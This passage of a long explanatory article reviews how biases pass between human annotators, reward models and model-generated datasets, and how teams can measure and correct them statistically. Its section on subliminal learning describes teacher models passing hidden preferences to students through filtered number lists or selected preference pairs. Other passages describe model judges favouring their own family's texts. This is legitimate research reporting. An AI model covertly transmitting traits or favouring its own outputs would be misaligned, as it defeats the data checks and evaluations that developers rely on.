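### Political statements written by a model

Those statements need scrutiny because GPT-3.5 wrote all of them. Fulay and colleagues chose this method because they knew of no large collection of political statements matched by topic. They write that they told GPT-3.5 to keep the two sides as similar as possible in style and length, but the prompt in their appendix contains only a request for 50 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements with a topic for each.

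Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statements on the wrong side. They also had Gemma, a small Google model, judge whether each statement was liberal or conservative. On average, it gave left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal and right-leaning ones a 65% probability of being conservative. Some right-leaning statements apparently used language more typical of the left, such as one about parents' freedom to choose early education that fits their values. Gemma may instead have been worse at recognising conservative positions. In either case, the check shows that most statements express the intended position, but it doesn't show that they argue for both sides equally well.

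GPT-3.5 may have written more persuasive or more careful statements for one side. A reward model that responds to such differences would seem politically slanted, and all 12 combinations would share the error. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that both the prompt and the model that wrote the statements could have introduced bias. Having people from each side write or edit their own statements would reduce this risk, though these writers would bring their own ideas of what the other side believes.

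It is also unclear what an unbiased score would be. Most of the printed statements are about what governments should do, and these have no correct answer for a model trained on truth to learn. Equal average scores are a reasonable target if the aim is political neutrality. But some statements also make factual claims, such as that clean energy will create jobs or that a universal basic income discourages work. Nobody checked whether the two sides' claims were equally well supported, so equal scores wouldn't necessarily be the most truthful.

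The study shows that reward models trained on apparently neutral facts can acquire a political slant, at least on these test statements. It doesn't show that the truth is politically slanted, or that this explains any slant in current chatbots. The largest Pythia model in the study had 6.9 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards.

No one seems to have published a replication of the study so far. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites it as evidence that language models can have political slants, and tests a way to make their answers more even-handed. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) examines a related question, how the training that follows pretraining changes whom model fact-checkers believe. It treats its results on party labels as secondary and reports them with other factors that might explain them.

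## How bias passes between people, models and new datasets

Developers use reward models to train chatbots, and they use chatbots to write or label data for other models. A slant like the left-leaning one Fulay and colleagues found in reward models could therefore reach a dataset that no person has labelled. The table shows what can happen to a person's bias at each step.

| Step | Copied | Amplified | Lost | Newly added |
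|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model learns from human text | Common opinions and uses of words | – | Views that people rarely write down | – |
| People's preferences train the model further | Raters' tastes | Their liking for familiar wording | Unusual answers that are just as good | Effects of the training settings |
| The model writes or labels data | Its idea of what a label means | Favourite phrases | Kinds of text it seldom writes | Give-away words, and sometimes self-preference |
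| The data trains the next model | Consistent errors in the labels | Errors that recur in every round | Rare kinds of text | Chance gaps in the sample |
| People label with a model's help | The model's suggestions | Agreement between annotators | Independent readings | Inflated scores for the model |

### Raters' taste for the familiar

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied people's tendency to prefer the more familiar-sounding of two equally good answers, which they call typicality bias. This fits older findings in psychology that people like things more after seeing them often and judge easy-to-read text as truer and better.

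Zhang and colleagues model the score that raters give an answer as

score = usefulness + α × log(probability of the answer) + noise

The probability comes from a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not trained on preferences. The model gives common phrasings high probabilities, so α measures how much raters reward familiarity.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with those from another.

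This is good evidence that raters preferred typical answers, but some of α may reflect real usefulness, because correctness is only one part of usefulness. A familiar phrasing may also be clearer, and a rater who finds a clear answer more helpful isn't biased.

Even a small preference can have a large effect, because of how developers train on it. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off is

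new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". When we insert the score from the first formula, the familiarity term becomes an extra factor of old probability^(α/β). The result is

new probability ∝ old probability^γ × e^(usefulness / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, and the trained model tells the jokes 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. If β is only a quarter of α, γ is 5, and the trained model tells the first joke 97% of the time. The raters' preference can be the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of β partly determines how much training amplifies it.

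We can't put the measured 0.57 directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

It is also unclear how much typicality bias contributes to mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, a family of models with a published version from each training stage. On a scale where 100% is the most varied, the base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the loss came before the model had learned from any preference ratings, so typicality bias in those ratings can't explain that part of the loss.

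*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and dataset, and that some models become more varied than the data they are supposed to match.

### What a different prompt recovers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, needs no new training. The user asks for, say, five jokes with the probability of each, instead of one joke. The most typical answer to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, but a typical list of five is varied. After preference training, Tulu 3 kept 66.8% of the base model's variety with this prompt and 23.8% with an ordinary one.

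People noticed the difference too. The next table shows how they rated pairs of texts, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Text | One request per text | Request for a list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, over 90% of the gain came from asking for a list, and asking for probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When asked for up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with a plain request for all answers and 87.2% with a request that included probabilities. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt, which goes in the model's general instructions, covered 77.6%, and a plain request placed there covered 76.3%.

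The choice of prompt can affect models trained on the output. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions with each kind of prompt, and trained three smaller models on them. The smaller models' average accuracy on three tests was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% when the prompt requested one question at a time, but rose to 34.3% when it requested a list and 36.1% when it requested a list with probabilities.

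Verbalized Sampling can at best restore the base model's output distribution, including its biases. When the researchers asked for the name of a US state, ordinary prompts kept producing California and Texas. With Verbalized Sampling, Claude Sonnet 4 gave probabilities close to each state's frequency in a large collection of training text. That works for a dataset meant to match those frequencies, but one meant to cover all 50 states equally would still be skewed.

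### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A favourite state is easy to spot by reading the output. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that models can also pass on preferences through data that doesn't seem to mention them, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

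In the original experiments, this worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise Cloud and colleagues' explanation in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. The instruction or training that gives a teacher its preference also slightly changes its other outputs, including the numbers. If a student starts with the same internal weights as the teacher did, learning to reproduce those outputs tends to move its weights towards the teacher's and give it the same preference.

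Tang and colleagues tested the condition with small models whose training history is public. They trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and counted how often a student's preference rose above that of every control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among these students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
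| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can happen without a shared base model, but it is much weaker and less common. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which tested larger models, students from the OLMo and Qwen families did not reliably acquire preferences for cats, dogs or tigers from numbers generated by the other family's model.

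Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters answered 11,000 unrelated requests. A student from the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, improved at counting letters after training on these answers, though it remained far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A student from a different model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

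Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that saves computing power by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their experiments, transfer was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the opening instructions used in its training, but in only 12.9% without them.

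Feng and colleagues found that the smallest LoRA add-ons passed on preferences most strongly when the learning rate was tuned for each add-on. With about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, the student model named the cat 87% of the time when trained with the smallest add-on, against 3% when the whole model was trained. Whole-model training could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer with whole-model training in a small model. The effect therefore isn't limited to LoRA, but it depends heavily on how developers train the student.

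Data with no visible sign of a preference may still contain a statistical one. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. Counting the numbers could reveal that signal, but reading the lists wouldn't. In this respect it resembles an annotation artefact, such as GPT-4's tendency to write "swimming" in false captions.

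A model can pass on a preference without writing anything. Feng and colleagues describe a method that chooses pairs from an existing set of human preferences, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. It gives every pair the weight

w = log-probability gap with the instruction − log-probability gap without it

where the gap is the preferred answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's. The instruction might be to love owls. Training on the highest-weighted pairs can give a student that preference, although the texts and ratings are unchanged. A developer who uses a model to filter human data can therefore introduce a bias through the choice of examples.

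In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher a strong preference. The results don't show how much of an ordinary leaning, such as a strict idea of toxicity, would pass on in the same way. But developers do train models on output from other versions of the same model, and checking those texts for slanted content may not be enough.

### How rare cases disappear

Models can also lose information when they train repeatedly on other models' output. Shumailov and colleagues studied this in 2024. According to Lago and colleagues' summary of the study, the models progressively lose the ability to represent rare events. Researchers call this model collapse. It happens over several generations of models, whereas mode collapse can happen within one.

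Chance alone can remove a dialect from a dataset. Suppose one in 100 jokes in a dataset uses a regional dialect. A model learns this share exactly and writes 100 new jokes, which become the only training data for the next model. The probability that none of them uses the dialect is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model can't learn that such jokes exist, so the dialect won't return in later datasets.

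In other runs the dialect becomes more common by chance, so its average share across runs stays at 1%. But the risk of losing it grows with every round, to about 53% after two rounds and 73% after five. A kind of joke with a 30% share has almost no chance of disappearing in a single round. Larger datasets reduce the risk, but very rare kinds can still disappear. With 10,000 jokes per round, a kind that makes up one in 10,000 has the same 37% chance of vanishing in the first round.

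Typicality bias would work faster, because it makes rare answers rarer in every round, even with bigger samples. If a model tells two equally good jokes 90% and 10% of the time, and each new generation goes through preference training with a γ of 2, the less common joke falls to 1.2% after one round and 0.015% after two.

These examples assume that each generation's output replaces the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that developers are more likely to add new data to what they already have. They trained series of small language models on short stories. The models' error in predicting the original kind of story rose when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the researchers kept the original stories and added generated ones.

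They also proved a similar result for a simple statistical model. If new data replaces old data, each round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds add ten times as much as one. If the data accumulates, the error added in round i shrinks in proportion to 1/i², so the total (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on) never exceeds about 1.64 times the error from the first round. If each new dataset is larger than the last but the original isn't kept, the error still grows without limit, though slowly.

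Keeping the original data largely prevents collapse in these experiments, but rare cases can still become rarer. If we keep the 100 original jokes and add 900 generated ones, the share that use the dialect could fall from 1% to 0.1%, but no lower. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar in models that generated pictures of faces. With accumulated data, the pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories.

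The language experiments also provide little evidence about human data in particular, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories. Avoiding collapse is a low standard. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which a model trained on accumulated data did worse than one trained only on real data, because so much of the accumulated data was synthetic. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists another remedy, adding new real data in every round.

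Keeping the human data also keeps its annotator bias. If the original annotators mistook a dialect for rudeness, each new model trained on their labels will learn the same mistake. Keeping the human data protects against further loss only if developers know which of their data came from people.

### When people follow the model

Bias can also pass from models back to people. Many teams have a model suggest labels and assume that the people checking them will correct its mistakes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this assumption with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York and marked which of 20 themes each one contained, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

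Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as text, with or without AI named as the source, or as highlighted answers on the screen. The workers' majority vote included 40% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, so telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not stop them from following the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues attribute the increase to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer they see.

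The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its average F1 score (out of 1) was 0.47 against the labels of workers who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons, so the rise came entirely from the change in the human labels. In a repeat with Llama 3.1, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

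GPT-4's suggestions could also change the conclusions of a study that uses the labels. One theme was that people based their vaccination decision on data. Workers without suggestions found this theme in four of the 200 excerpts, and those who saw the suggestions as text found it in 19. An analyst would call this motive rare based on the first set of labels but count it among the more common ones based on the second.

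The workers without suggestions weren't necessarily right. They had to keep 20 themes in mind and often disagreed, and the suggestions may have reminded the other workers of themes they would have missed. Schroeder and colleagues compared the results with labels from other crowd workers rather than from experts, so they can't tell which set was better. Even if the suggestions improved the labels, the 0.79 would still overstate how well the model matches people who decide for themselves.

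Standard quality checks would probably miss the problem, because showing several annotators the same suggestions increases their agreement. When the suggested answers were highlighted, all five workers chose 38% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested, compared with 8% when they saw no suggestions. The workers who saw suggestions also reported more confidence, and they failed simple comprehension questions about as often as the others. They took longer too, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without suggestions, although they may have spent some of the extra time on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

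Specialists might resist a model's suggestions better than crowd workers do. This task was also deliberately ambiguous, and clearer tasks might leave less room for anchoring. The safest way to measure a model's accuracy is still to have people label the texts before they see the model's answers.

Some people hired to produce data may use a language model to do it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid crowd workers to summarise research abstracts. They recorded keystrokes, which can reveal pasted text, and trained a classifier to recognise model-written summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

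A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated model use at about 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use models and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The model-assisted summaries were good but similar to one another. However, workers who were asked not to use models included fewer of the keywords that carried essential information.

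These estimates are from 2023, and chatbots have become much more common since. They also concern summaries, which chatbots write easily, so the rate of chatbot use may be quite different among people choosing labels. But a dataset can contain model-written text even when its makers paid people to write it. If a developer keeps such a dataset as the human-written data, it will preserve rare cases less well than expected, and a model tested on it may score well for matching another model's output.

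## How to test whether a bias has gone, and how to correct for it

A team that switches from people to a model often replaces its writers and its annotators at the same time. If the new dataset differs from the old one, the cause could be the texts or the labels. If it doesn't differ, the model may have copied the old bias. To separate these possibilities, the team can build four datasets: human texts with human labels, human texts with model labels, model texts with human labels, and model texts with model labels.

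### Four datasets and a fresh panel

The team should choose the target before it sees any results, or it could pick whichever one makes its existing labels look best. Suppose a website wants toxicity labels that match its users' judgements. It recruits a new panel of users, who label a random sample from each dataset without seeing the existing labels or knowing who wrote the texts. If the target were an external fact, the team would check the claims against evidence instead.

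The panel that checks the labels has to represent the target population. If it comes from the same pool as the original annotators, it will probably share their mistakes, and the labels will look unbiased even if they aren't.

The next table uses invented numbers to show three possible results when the original annotators marked comments in a certain dialect as toxic too often. The first number in each cell is the share of comments in the dialect labeled toxic minus the share the panel judged toxic, in percentage points. The second is the same difference for friendly swearing.

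| Texts | Labels | Bias removed | Bias transferred | Bias replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | +12, 0 | +12, 0 | +12, 0 |
| Human | Model | 0, 0 | +12, 0 | 0, +9 |
| Model | Human | +12, 0 | +12, 0 | +12, 0 |
| Model | Model | 0, 0 | +12, 0 | 0, +9 |

The human labels are equally biased whoever writes the texts, because the annotators keep their mistaken idea, so the three results differ only in the rows with model labels. A team that measured only the dialect comments would think a bias had been removed when another had replaced it, so the sample should also include other kinds of text that a model might mislabel.

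The sample must also be large enough. If the labels and the panel disagree on 20% of the dialect comments, checking 400 of them per dataset measures the difference to within about 4 points. That would reveal a bias of 12 points but could easily miss one of 3.

The four datasets can also be used to test whether a model labels its own texts differently. Suppose the labels are 12 points too strict when people write and label the texts, 4 when people write and the model labels, and 10 when the model writes and people label. If the effects of writer and annotator simply add up, the labels should be 4 + 10 − 12 = 2 points too strict when the model does both. If they are 6 points too lenient instead, the model is 8 points more lenient towards its own texts than expected from the other three datasets.

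*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tests for self-preference in three families of models. It uses the six pairs in which judge and writer come from different families to estimate how generously each judge scores and how highly judges rate each writer. If a judge scores its own family's texts higher than these estimates predict, the paper counts the difference as self-preference.

The study also varies the name given as a text's author. In earlier work by the same researcher on human-written texts, Claude scored one text 0.77 points higher when it carried a rival model's name, while Gemini scored another 0.28 points lower. Model-written texts showed similar patterns, which is a good reason to hide the writer's identity from both human and model judges.

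Many studies run only part of this comparison. *DarkBench* (2025), a test for manipulative chatbot behaviour, used three models to label chatbot answers and checked whether each scored its own family differently than the other two did. This can reveal favouritism by one model, but not leniency that all three share.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), one model both wrote some of the texts and sorted texts by topic. The researchers had two other models repeat the sorting on a subset, and the most common topics stayed much the same. They had tried labelling about 100 texts by hand, but found this costly and unreliable because the topics were varied. Without human labels, they can't rule out an error common to all three models.

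Comparing labels doesn't reveal which texts are missing, so the panel should also sort the texts by kind, and the team should compare the results with a random sample of real comments from the site.

### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Once a team knows that a model's labels lean one way, it can correct an overall result without having people relabel everything. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that combines many model labels with a small random sample of human ones. For an average, the formula is

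corrected average = mean model label on all texts + mean of (human label − model label) on the checked texts

Suppose a model labels 38% of 10,000 comments as toxic. People then check a random sample of 500. The model labeled 40% of the sample as toxic, and the people label 30% as toxic. The model's figure for the sample is 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 comments is 38 − 10 = 28%.

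The result is lower than the 30% from the human labels alone because the sample happened to have a slightly higher share of comments that the model labels toxic than the whole collection does. The model's labels on the other comments can be used to adjust for this.

The approximate 95% confidence interval is

corrected average ± 1.96 × √(variance of (model label − human label) / checked texts + variance of model labels / all texts)

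Suppose the model wrongly marked 60 of the 500 checked comments as toxic and missed 10 toxic ones. The combined method then gives an interval of 28% ± 3.3 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 30% ± 4.0 points, and the team would need about 740 human labels to match the combined method's precision.

The method can also make the estimate less precise. If the model wrongly marked 100 comments and missed 50, its total would still be 10 points too high, but the interval would grow to ± 4.8 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing how much weight to give the model. With full weight, the estimate is 28%, and with none it is the 30% from the human labels alone. The weight depends on how well the model's labels predict the human ones, so a poor model has little influence.

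Human labels remain the main cost. For an interval of ±2 points, the team in the first example would need about 1,600 checked comments, compared with about 2,000 without model labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such samples and warns that researchers who treat model labels as gold labels will plan for too few human labels.

### Comparing groups

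Researchers often want to compare groups, and even an accurate model can mislead them when they do. Suppose half of the comments are in a dialect, and 20% of comments are toxic both inside and outside it. If a model labels all of the toxic comments correctly but also marks another 20% of the dialect comments as toxic, it is right 90% of the time but makes toxicity look twice as common in the dialect as outside it.

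Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, ran a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate. When they used these labels without correction in a statistical comparison, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, gives every text an adjusted label:

adjusted label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / probability of checking the text

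The second part applies only to texts that people have checked. The prediction comes from a model trained on the checked texts to guess the human label from the language model's label and other information, such as who wrote the text.

In the earlier example, the probability of checking is 500 / 10,000, or 0.05. If the predicted label is 1 (toxic) and people say 0, the adjusted label is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05 = −19. This makes no sense as a label for that comment, but the adjusted labels give the right average, apart from sampling error, because each checked text stands in for 20 texts. If the predictions are the model's own labels, the average is again 28%. Researchers can use the adjusted labels in place of ordinary ones in a regression.

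Comments don't all need the same probability of being checked. A team could check one in five dialect comments and one in 30 of the others, as long as it records these probabilities and every comment has some chance of selection. If people check whichever comments look interesting, the correction has no sound basis. It also fails if the checked texts come from a different website or period than the data being corrected.

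The correction can work with few human labels, though not perfectly. According to *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023), Egami and colleagues applied it to 17 labelling tasks with only 25 gold labels each. The confidence intervals contained the right value more than 86% of the time on every task, well above 40% but still below the intended 95%.

### The panel's own bias remains

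These methods correct the model's estimate towards the judgments of whoever checks the sample, so any difference between that panel's judgments and the target remains. If a different panel had called 36% of the 500 comments toxic, the corrected estimate would have been 38 − 4 = 34%. Both calculations are right, but each estimates the share of all 10,000 comments that its own panel would call toxic.

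Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, tested how much this matters with about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They asked whether logged-in editors made fewer personal attacks than other editors. When they treated the statistical consensus of a separate group of crowd workers as the correct answer, the odds of an attack were about a quarter as high for logged-in editors as for the others.

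A simple text classifier gave odds of slightly over a third. Correcting it with the majority label of two crowd workers barely helped, leaving the odds at about a third. Even crowd workers' random mistakes can cause this, because random errors in yes-or-no labels also tend to make groups look more alike than they are.

Chew and Williams therefore add a third layer. Crowd workers label a random sample, and an expert reviews a random part of it. Suppose an expert reviews 100 of the 500 comments in the earlier example and labels 6 percentage points more of them toxic than the first panel did. The simplest version of this correction would raise the estimate from 28% to 34%.

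With the extra layer, the Wikipedia estimate was almost exactly right, and its typical error was about 15% smaller than when Chew and Williams used only the reviewed labels. The expert can concentrate on comments the crowd workers disagree on, but some comments they agree on must also have a chance of review, because otherwise nobody would find the mistakes the workers share.

The expert's bias would remain. In the Wikipedia test, the reviewed labels came from the same consensus that defined the correct answer, so they were right by definition. The test shows that the method can recover a chosen standard from a few reviewed labels, but it doesn't show that the standard is good.

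### Finding ambiguous texts and revising the codebook

Correcting for bias assumes that each text has one right label, which may not be true if the codebook is unclear. Nakamura and colleagues found that models' labels differ most on the texts that people disagree about, and they propose using these differences to improve the codebook. Several models label the texts, people read those that received different labels, and the team revises the codebook until further changes no longer help.

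*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two education experts had written a codebook with 29 kinds of tutoring move. Six models used an early version to label 6,595 remarks by tutors. The researchers then compared several ways of revising that version and measured how often the models' combined labels matched the experts' on 4,032 other remarks.

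| Codebook | Match with the experts |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model without expert help | 53.1% |
| Model's revisions, edited by experts | 52.0–53.7% |
| Revised by a model after experts labelled and explained contested remarks | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version, after six months | 57.8% |

For the successful revision, each expert spent about three hours working through 60 contested remarks. A model could evidently use the disagreements only when someone told it how to resolve them. But the experts had already learned from six months of labelling, and teams without that experience might do worse. The gain was also measured against the experts' own labels, so it shows that models learned to follow these two people more closely.

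In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) have a person read five to ten examples of each common mismatch between the model's labels and the gold labels. The person decides whether the model broke a clear rule, the gold label is wrong, the codebook is unclear, or the case requires a decision about what the concept means. Tai and Li revise the codebook only when the same unclear rule explains most of the examples, and they test the revision on new texts.

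Codebooks can leave out many of the rules that annotators use. One of the two that Tai and Li examined sorts politicians' statements about European summits by whether they claim credit or shift blame. The original annotators, who had trained together, agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.78. Other people using the published codebook reached about 0.43, so the first team probably relied on unwritten rules. Tai and Li's revisions to both codebooks reduced the targeted errors on new texts, although some changes helped one model and not another.

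### Bounds for what remains unclear

Some texts stay ambiguous even with a good codebook. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting the range of results that different reasonable labels would give. For a share of toxic comments, the limits are

lowest = share of clearly toxic comments

highest = share of clearly toxic comments + share of ambiguous comments

If 25% of comments are clearly toxic and 10% are ambiguous, the toxic share lies between 25% and 35%. People need to read only a random sample to estimate the ambiguous share. Suppose the models disagree strongly on 8% of all comments. In the sample, they disagree strongly on 9%, and people judge 11% to be ambiguous. As in the earlier correction, adding the difference of 2 percentage points to the 8% gives an estimate of 10%.

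Nakamura and colleagues applied their method to a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. They reviewed about 200 of 4,525 passages and found 24 ambiguous. In one, the speaker called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but didn't mention the Security Council, though the definition seemed to require it. Labeling such passages differently could reverse the direction of an estimated difference between groups of countries. Design-based supervised learning gave a much narrower range, because it treats the majority label as correct even for these passages.

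The bounds are deliberately pessimistic, because they cover the unlikely case where every ambiguous passage falls on whichever side changes the result most. They also make little sense when the aim is to measure a population's judgements, because the split in opinion is then the result being measured.

### Errors that all the models share

Disagreement between models can't reveal a mistake they all make. Suppose every model takes a certain kind of irony literally, and 4% of comments contain it. The models agree on these comments, so nobody reviews them, and a majority vote confirms the wrong label. A random check of 500 comments would include about 20 of them.

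Such errors are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences for entailment, contradiction or neither. The standard was the majority label of 100 people per pair. Kohli then calculated how many independent annotators the models were worth:

effective votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

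The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. On a second dataset, the vote scored 77.7% and the best model 84.2%.

All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong for about 29 of them. A team that reviewed only the pairs on which the models disagreed would have missed all of these errors. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that divide people, so some of the "errors" may be the choice of a large minority. Including such pairs makes the models look worse when answers are scored against a single correct label, but it doesn't make the models' agreement more informative.

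Questions with an answer key show the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the vote could be wrong even when other models had answered correctly.

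Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why variety has a limited effect. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of r, then

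share of false claims that both accept = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose two models each accept 25% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families by one method, both would accept 13.0% of them. With 0.26, the average across families, both would accept 11.1%. Using two models that each accept only 20% would help more than mixing families, since both would accept 9.8% even at the higher correlation. The measured shares that both accepted were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and mixing families gave no benefit by a second method.

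Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both models accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. The method also needs claims with a clear opposite, so it is of little use for humour.

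A team can't rely on the model that best matches its human labels to be the least biased. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025), models agreed with each other more than with the manual labels, and a higher F1 score did not reliably mean less bias. A model can make fewer errors than another and still be more biased if more of its errors go in the same direction.

### Keeping each annotator's labels

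If the goal is to measure what a population thinks, correcting annotators' answers towards a single label discards information. Researchers have instead developed models that learn from each annotator's labels separately. Xu and Jurgens sort these models into three families.

The oldest family of methods assumes that every text has a hidden correct label. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 starts with a rough estimate of these labels, uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats. Suppose two annotators both mark 90% of toxic comments as toxic, but one also marks 5% of harmless comments as toxic and the other 30%. The first is 18 times as likely to apply the label to a toxic comment as to a harmless one, and the second only three times as likely, so the method gives more weight to a "toxic" label from the first.

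This suits factual questions and written definitions, but it can't correct a shared mistake. Kohli tried it on the nine models, and also tried giving more accurate models more weight. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the vote's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent votes.

The second family predicts each annotator's label instead of assuming that each text has a single correct one. One shared model processes the text, and a separate final layer for each annotator turns the result into a label. This works best with a few annotators who have each labelled many texts. The third family represents each annotator by a list of numbers learned from their labels, which makes it practical to include thousands of people with only a few labels each. Some of these models predict the spread of answers directly, for example that 40%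 of an audience would find a joke funny.

Models that share information between annotators tend to do best. If someone has labelled only ten comments and marked eight as toxic, they may be strict or may have received unusually nasty comments. The model therefore moves its estimate of their strictness towards the average, and gives their own labels more weight as they label more comments.

These tests and corrections require datasets that keep individual labels and record which ones came from the same person. Few datasets also describe the annotators' backgrounds, but that information may not help much.

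Evidence on how well models can imitate individual annotators is mixed. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce the labels and explanations of four annotators in each of two datasets. Giving a small language model 50 examples of an annotator's work in the prompt produced weak and unstable imitations. Training a separate add-on for each annotator worked better. Further training the model to prefer the annotator's own answer to another person's made the imitations easier to recognise.

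In VariErr, though, the two answers in this further training had the same label, so the model mainly learned how someone explains their choices. Its more recognisable imitations are therefore weak evidence that it would predict new labels better.

A team that predicts each annotator's answers must still decide how much weight to give each annotator. Suppose 30% of younger annotators and 60% of older ones find a joke funny. If 70% of the annotators are young, the average is 39%. If the audience is half young and half old, the right figure is 45%, which the team can get by weighting the two groups equally. Weighting helps only with differences the team has recorded, and age and gender explain little of the variation in people's taste in jokes.

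### Which remedy fits which target

The target determines who should check the sample, and which correction makes sense.

| Target | Who or what to check a random sample against | Suitable correction | Bias that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
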